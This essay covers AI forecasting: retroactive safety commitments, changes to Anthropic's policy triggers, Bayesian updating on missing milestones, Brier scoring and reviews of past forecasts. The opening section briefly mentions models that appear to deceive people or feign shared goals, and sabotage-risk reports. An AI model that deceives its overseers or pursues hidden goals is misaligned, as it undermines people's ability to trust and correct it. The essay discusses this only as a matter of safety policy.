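Critics who suspect companies of relaxing their standards as AI advances have proposed "retroactive" commitments. Developers would imagine what they would have promised a few years ago, then act as if they had promised it. Someone writing in 2020 might have wanted a pause as soon as an AI appeared to deceive people or pretend to share their goals. Models have since behaved in ways that at least resemble this. Supporters of the proposal say that doubt about whether a model has strictly met the condition doesn't justify continuing, because developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

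The best reply is that early triggers would often have been set badly. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards of the time might look ill-conceived after another year or two. Painter, for example, notes that early policies referred to AI that could spread across the internet and pay for its own computing power, but he came to think that automated AI research was the more important turning point. Defenders of later triggers add that a pause in 2023 would have deprived researchers of valuable opportunities to study alignment and prevented almost no risk.

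A fairer test would also use triggers that companies actually published, since it is easy in hindsight to invent a promise that today's models would break. When a company replaces a trigger, it could report for a year or two whether its models would have met the old one and what the old policy would then have required.

Until February 2026, the next trigger for AI research in Anthropic's policy was a model that could do everything expected of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Once a model met it, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this trigger, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the trigger and the obligation. Anthropic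 says it deliberately changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, and it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models. But in May, METR found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

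The old trigger might still not have been met in November, since METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. The old policy also had a higher trigger for a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress in one. If the company had been found to meet that trigger, it would presumably have had to make at least the affirmative case, and to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards and did not use its escape clause. Under the current policy, much the same finding requires Anthropic to work towards safety goals it sets for itself.

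## Revising the forecast and scoring it

Every month without the milestone rules out some of the dates when it might have arrived, so a forecaster has to revise the forecast even when there is no news.

### When the milestone hasn't arrived

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year, and it hasn't arrived by the end of June. The first half of the year had 20 of those 40 points, and they are gone. Of the 80 points that remain, 20 belong to the second half of 2027:

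$$P(\text{second half of 2027}\,|\,\text{not by June}) = \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 25\%$$

A forecast might give a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in each half of the period before 2028 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2028 or later. If the first half passes without the milestone, the remaining chances have to be scaled up so that they add up to 100%. The chance for the second half rises from 20% to 25%, and the chance of arrival in 2028 or later rises from 60% to 75%. Giving the second half the full 40%, as if the milestone were overdue, would be a mistake.

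How far the median moves depends on the probability the forecaster gave to later years. If she had spread another 40% evenly over 2028, her median has moved by only three months in the six that have passed, from the end of March 2028 to the end of June.

People often move the date back by exactly the time elapsed, so that a milestone 15 months away in January is still 15 months away in July. Moving the date changes the forecast and needs a reason. One reason would be a constant hazard. For example, if two governments are equally likely to sign an agreement in any month until they do, the expected wait stays the same as time passes. Another would be a six-month halt in the research leading to the milestone. But if the relevant measurements kept rising on trend during those six months, the milestone should be closer in July than it was in January.

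When a forecast has a long tail, its median can move later by more than the time that has passed. The invented forecast in the first section had a median in autumn 2030. If nothing has arrived by the end of 2028, the median moves to the end of 2032, because so much of the remaining probability lies far in the future.

The wait also changes how much a forecaster should trust each of her models. Suppose she trusts two models equally, and they give the milestone a 60% and a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If the year ends without it, the weight on the faster model should fall to

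$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 31\%$$

A forecast should change little when an event hasn't happened by a date the forecaster thought was probably too early. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 50% chance by November 2027. If it hasn't arrived by January, the chance that it arrives by November falls only to 44% (40 ÷ 90).

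### One forecaster's record

During 2026 Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier while the milestones failed to arrive, because news about the pace of progress outweighed the waiting.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Starting point |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons, and a lower required horizon |
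| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | Three methods gave similar dates, and events were going about 75% as fast as in AI 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Some time in 2027 (previously the end of 2028) | METR's report on Anthropic |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues adopted a new version of METR's tests and added newly measured models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

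The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation. If nobody at those companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do has to count slightly in its favour. More generally, if the absence of some evidence would make a forecaster choose a later date, finding that evidence should make them choose an earlier one.

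The August forecast may also differ slightly from the earlier two in what it predicts, because the AI Futures Project settled only then on forecasts that exclude deliberate slowdowns. This probably matters little for a date as close as 2027, but anyone who keeps such a record should write the condition beside each date.

Kokotajlo's record for AGI goes back further. The AI Futures Project reconstructed most of it from old posts and messages:

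| Forecast made | Median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

The early entries are rough because the project inferred the first two from his probabilities for 2040, and the third was originally a date for a "point of no return".

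### Responsiveness and noise

A consistent forecaster can't predict the direction of her next revision to the probability of a fixed event. If she expects to raise it next month, she should raise it now. Over many revisions, some should therefore be upward and others downward.

The size of a forecaster's changes is also informative. Suppose she starts at probability p and revises until events settle the question. If she is consistent, the squares of her changes add up, on average, to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if she starts at 50%.

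If a forecaster moves from 50% to 30%, 60%, 35% and back to 60%, the squared changes already add up to 0.255, and the question is still open. If another climbs from 50% to 100% in five steps of ten points, they add up to only 0.05. A single question proves nothing, but over dozens of questions the first pattern means the forecaster is reacting to noise, and the second means she is reacting too slowly.

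This test needs probabilities for a fixed date, so nobody can run it on Kokotajlo's medians. His AGI median moved about two and a half years later over eleven months of 2025, far more than the passage of time alone would justify. It then moved about a year and a half earlier in one quarter. The reversal suggests that he isn't defending a favourite date. But it also shows how weakly the evidence determines his median, so a ministry shouldn't rebuild a ten-year programme each time he publishes a new one.

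Zvi thought many of the forecasters who moved their dates in November were only correcting earlier failures to update, since AI companies had been describing their internal pace for months. He also asked whether the forecasters were really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

Readers need to know why a forecast changed to judge whether the change was a response to new evidence or just noise. Eli Lifland had moved his median for AGI to 2038 by January 2024 and to 2035 by the middle of that year, but he has since forgotten exactly why he made either change. He recorded that a later move, from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, came partly from corrections to his model. Such corrections are evidence about the model's reliability rather than the speed of AI progress.

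### Grading AI 2027

A detailed scenario can also help with revision, because forecasters can compare the pace of actual events with the pace it described. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reported that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted.

For example, if a benchmark score takes 12 months to reach a level the scenario predicted in 8, the pace is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. The project graded 15 predictions. Averaging them by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was close to schedule. The project preferred the lower, category-based figure because it is less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI can do with it.

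That choice affects the forecast. AI 2027, published in April 2025, forecasts that AI will go from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. The start of that year was 21 months away. At 65% of the forecast pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of the process to December 2027. At 84%, they become 25, which moves it to May 2027. The project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. After adjusting for that, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the whole process.

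By August the project put the pace at 70% to 90%. The pace may have risen, but the list of predictions had also changed. The forecasters removed the oldest predictions and graded AI's speed-up of research separately for public and internal models. They also left out the computing power of China's largest AI company because they lacked data. To show that the pace had risen, they would have needed to grade the same list both times.

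The measure also depends on an accurate starting estimate. When the scenario came out, METR had not yet published its study of how AI affected experienced programmers, and the AI Futures Project now thinks it overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. The project's estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so a real improvement during the year looked like almost no progress.

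The project graded its own qualitative predictions and found most of them on pace. It admitted that one passage about how companies train their models had already been true at publication. It had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most. The scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, and by August the project conceded that this had not happened. One reader pointed out that a claim that a model is aligned can't be graded until something goes wrong.

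Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks. He reports that inside OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 implied. His data come from OpenAI and Google, since Anthropic has not released comparable detail. Still, his criticism is a reason not to assume that a pace of 75% so far will hold to the end of the story, where the tasks are much messier.

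### The Brier score

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, the square of its distance from the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - \text{outcome})^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters score best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. If events that a forecaster considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time, she will average 0.21 by writing 70%, but 0.30 by writing 100% to sound decisive.

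*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a real example, a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. Between November 2024 and January 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Some of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are before safeguards are applied.

| Would OpenAI raise its rating for... | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
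|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, to medium? | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, to medium? | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to high? | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. But the third outcome was open to interpretation. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. Epoch AI, which reviewed the survey after the year ended, counted it as a yes. Without that question, the average is 0.14, clearly better than guessing. One decision by a judge nearly doubled the score, so when there are only a few questions, the judge's rules matter as much as the scoring formula.

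### When the condition fails

Conditional forecasts also can't be scored when their condition isn't met. An earlier example gave the United States and China a 50% chance of signing an agreement by the end of 2028. It put the chance that nobody would build superintelligence by the end of 2035 at 60% with an agreement and 10% without one. If there is no agreement and a company builds superintelligence in 2033, nobody can tell whether 60% was a better forecast than 5% or 95% would have been.

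She can still score the branch that occurred. Her 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01, which is excellent. But a good score on what happens without a treaty is only indirect evidence that she understands treaties. The cases where a condition is met may also be unusual. If governments pause AI development mainly when the danger is high, a record built from actual pauses is weak evidence of how well a forecaster would judge a pause in safer times.

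She can also score the probability of the condition. Her 50% earns 0.25, the same as a coin toss. With a logarithmic score, the two parts add up neatly. The chance she gave to the path that occurred was 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and

$$-\log_2 0.45 = -\log_2 0.5 - \log_2 0.9 \approx 1 + 0.15$$

Most of her penalty came from her forecast of the diplomacy, and very little came from her forecast of what followed. This scoring method keeps forecasters from escaping all blame by choosing conditions that never happen. It still can't test their forecasts for conditions that didn't occur, and skill at predicting whether an agreement will be signed may not carry over to predicting its consequences.

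A third remedy is to use conditions that will be settled soon. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6% and called the lack of intermediate predictions unfortunate. Questions such as "If AI can do a given research task by June, will it do a harder one by December?" could test the forecast several times before the predicted date. But short-run questions may have little to do with the long-run dispute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions due by 2030 to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

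Asking more questions helps, but only somewhat. If a forecaster makes fifty conditional forecasts and each condition has a 10% chance of being met, she can expect to score about five of them.

Scoring a forecast's inputs can sometimes teach us more than scoring only its final date. A reader commenting on the AI 2027 grades quotes Scott Alexander's review of an older AI forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms about 4 times as efficient and the second makes them 243 times as efficient. The two good inputs couldn't compensate for that error, and a single score for the final date wouldn't have shown where it was.

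### What forecasters expected of 2025

The respondents to the AI Digest survey were not typical of the public. Half expected machines that outperform workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad. Even so, Epoch AI found that they underestimated several of the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
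|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

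On most benchmarks, the respondents' intervals were about as wide as they should have been. The revenue intervals were much too narrow. (This is a rough check, because everyone who answered a question faced the same single outcome.)

The overall FrontierMath forecast of 40% looks more accurate than it was because it combined two errors in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The second error was smaller, but it shows that a single dramatic result can lead people to raise their forecasts too much.

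The respondents also started from old figures on two of the questions where their forecasts were most clearly too low. The survey materials gave 35% as the best Cybench score, although a US government institute had already measured 45%. For revenue, the materials gave $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The revenue forecast would have been too low even with the newer figure. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

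People who expected transformative AI after 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected it earlier, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to show whose long-range forecasts were better.

### A trial that surprised the experts

Forecasters made the opposite error when predicting the results of a laboratory experiment. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One randomly chosen group could use the internet, while the other could also use language models from summer 2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

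| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial found no statistically significant difference between the two results, and so no clear benefit from the models. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the largest errors, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But the study included only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were too noisy to show whether forecasting skill beats expertise.

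Three months later, Parry and colleagues questioned 65 of the forecasters again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. After hearing the trial's results, 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A modest change seems right, since the trial covered only three tasks and used models that companies have since surpassed.

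The researchers also asked for forecasts conditional on the results of a future trial. If 25% of novices with language models succeeded, against 5% without, the median forecast for the chance of an outbreak was 0.7%. If half of the novices with models succeeded, it was 1.3%. The trial may well produce neither result, because the forecasters expected only 7% of novices with models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Even if it did produce one of them, whether an outbreak occurred in a single year would be almost no evidence of whether the chance was 0.7% or 0.3%.

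Forecasters' overestimate of what novices would achieve in a laboratory is hard to compare with the error in the AI Digest survey. Respondents to that survey had thought OpenAI would probably not raise its biological rating to high, so they underestimated the company's assessment of what its model could do. Anyone who corrects a forecast for past errors has to check that the earlier question measured the same kind of thing.

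### Eighteen months of forecasts that were mostly too slow

Todd (2026) makes the broadest comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Looking back over 18 months, he found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were generally a little too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

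The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the proof holds, his Brier score on that question is 0.86, close to the worst possible.

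Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had accelerated in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

Forecasters expected some changes to come more slowly than they did, but most were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

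The comparison is less decisive than you would expect from the number of questions, because eighteen months of related questions are closer to one observation than to dozens. If AI had slowed down in 2025, most of the benchmark forecasts would have been wrong together in the other direction, and the cautious groups would have looked more accurate. Todd was also scoring himself, though the results weren't flattering to him. The company leaders' boldest claims, such as powerful AI by early 2027, had not yet reached their deadlines.

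### Why adding time is not a general cure

| Forecasters | Too slow or too low | Too fast or too high |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Hacking tasks, revenue, biological rating | Software repairs, public concern |
| Superforecasters | Benchmarks and revenue | Laboratory trial, by the least |
| AI experts | Benchmarks, by less | |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts | | Laboratory trial |
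| General public | Benchmarks | |
| AI company leaders | | Capabilities, by a little |

If a planner in early 2025 had added a year to every forecast date, the company leaders' forecasts would have become more accurate and most of the benchmark forecasts less accurate. Adding time is a good correction for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But outsiders' forecasts about a technology that thousands of other people are building aren't necessarily too early.

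Individual forecasters also err in both directions. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the next five years that Astral Codex Ten describes as remarkably accurate. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

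Lifland's experience is the clearest example of why a fixed correction is risky. In August 2026, he forecast the automated coder for January 2030, later than his model's date, because a similar correction had worked well for him in 2025. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. The August forecast may still prove right, but his later judgment implies that the correction moved it in the wrong direction.

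A forecaster who suspects mistakes she can't identify has more reason to widen her interval than to move its centre. If her 80% intervals for revenue have contained the actual figure 58% of the time, she should widen the next ones at both ends, unless her misses have mostly been on one side. Zvi applies the same standard to plans, rejecting any that needs superintelligence to arrive after 2027 and any that needs it to arrive in 2027 and has no fallback.
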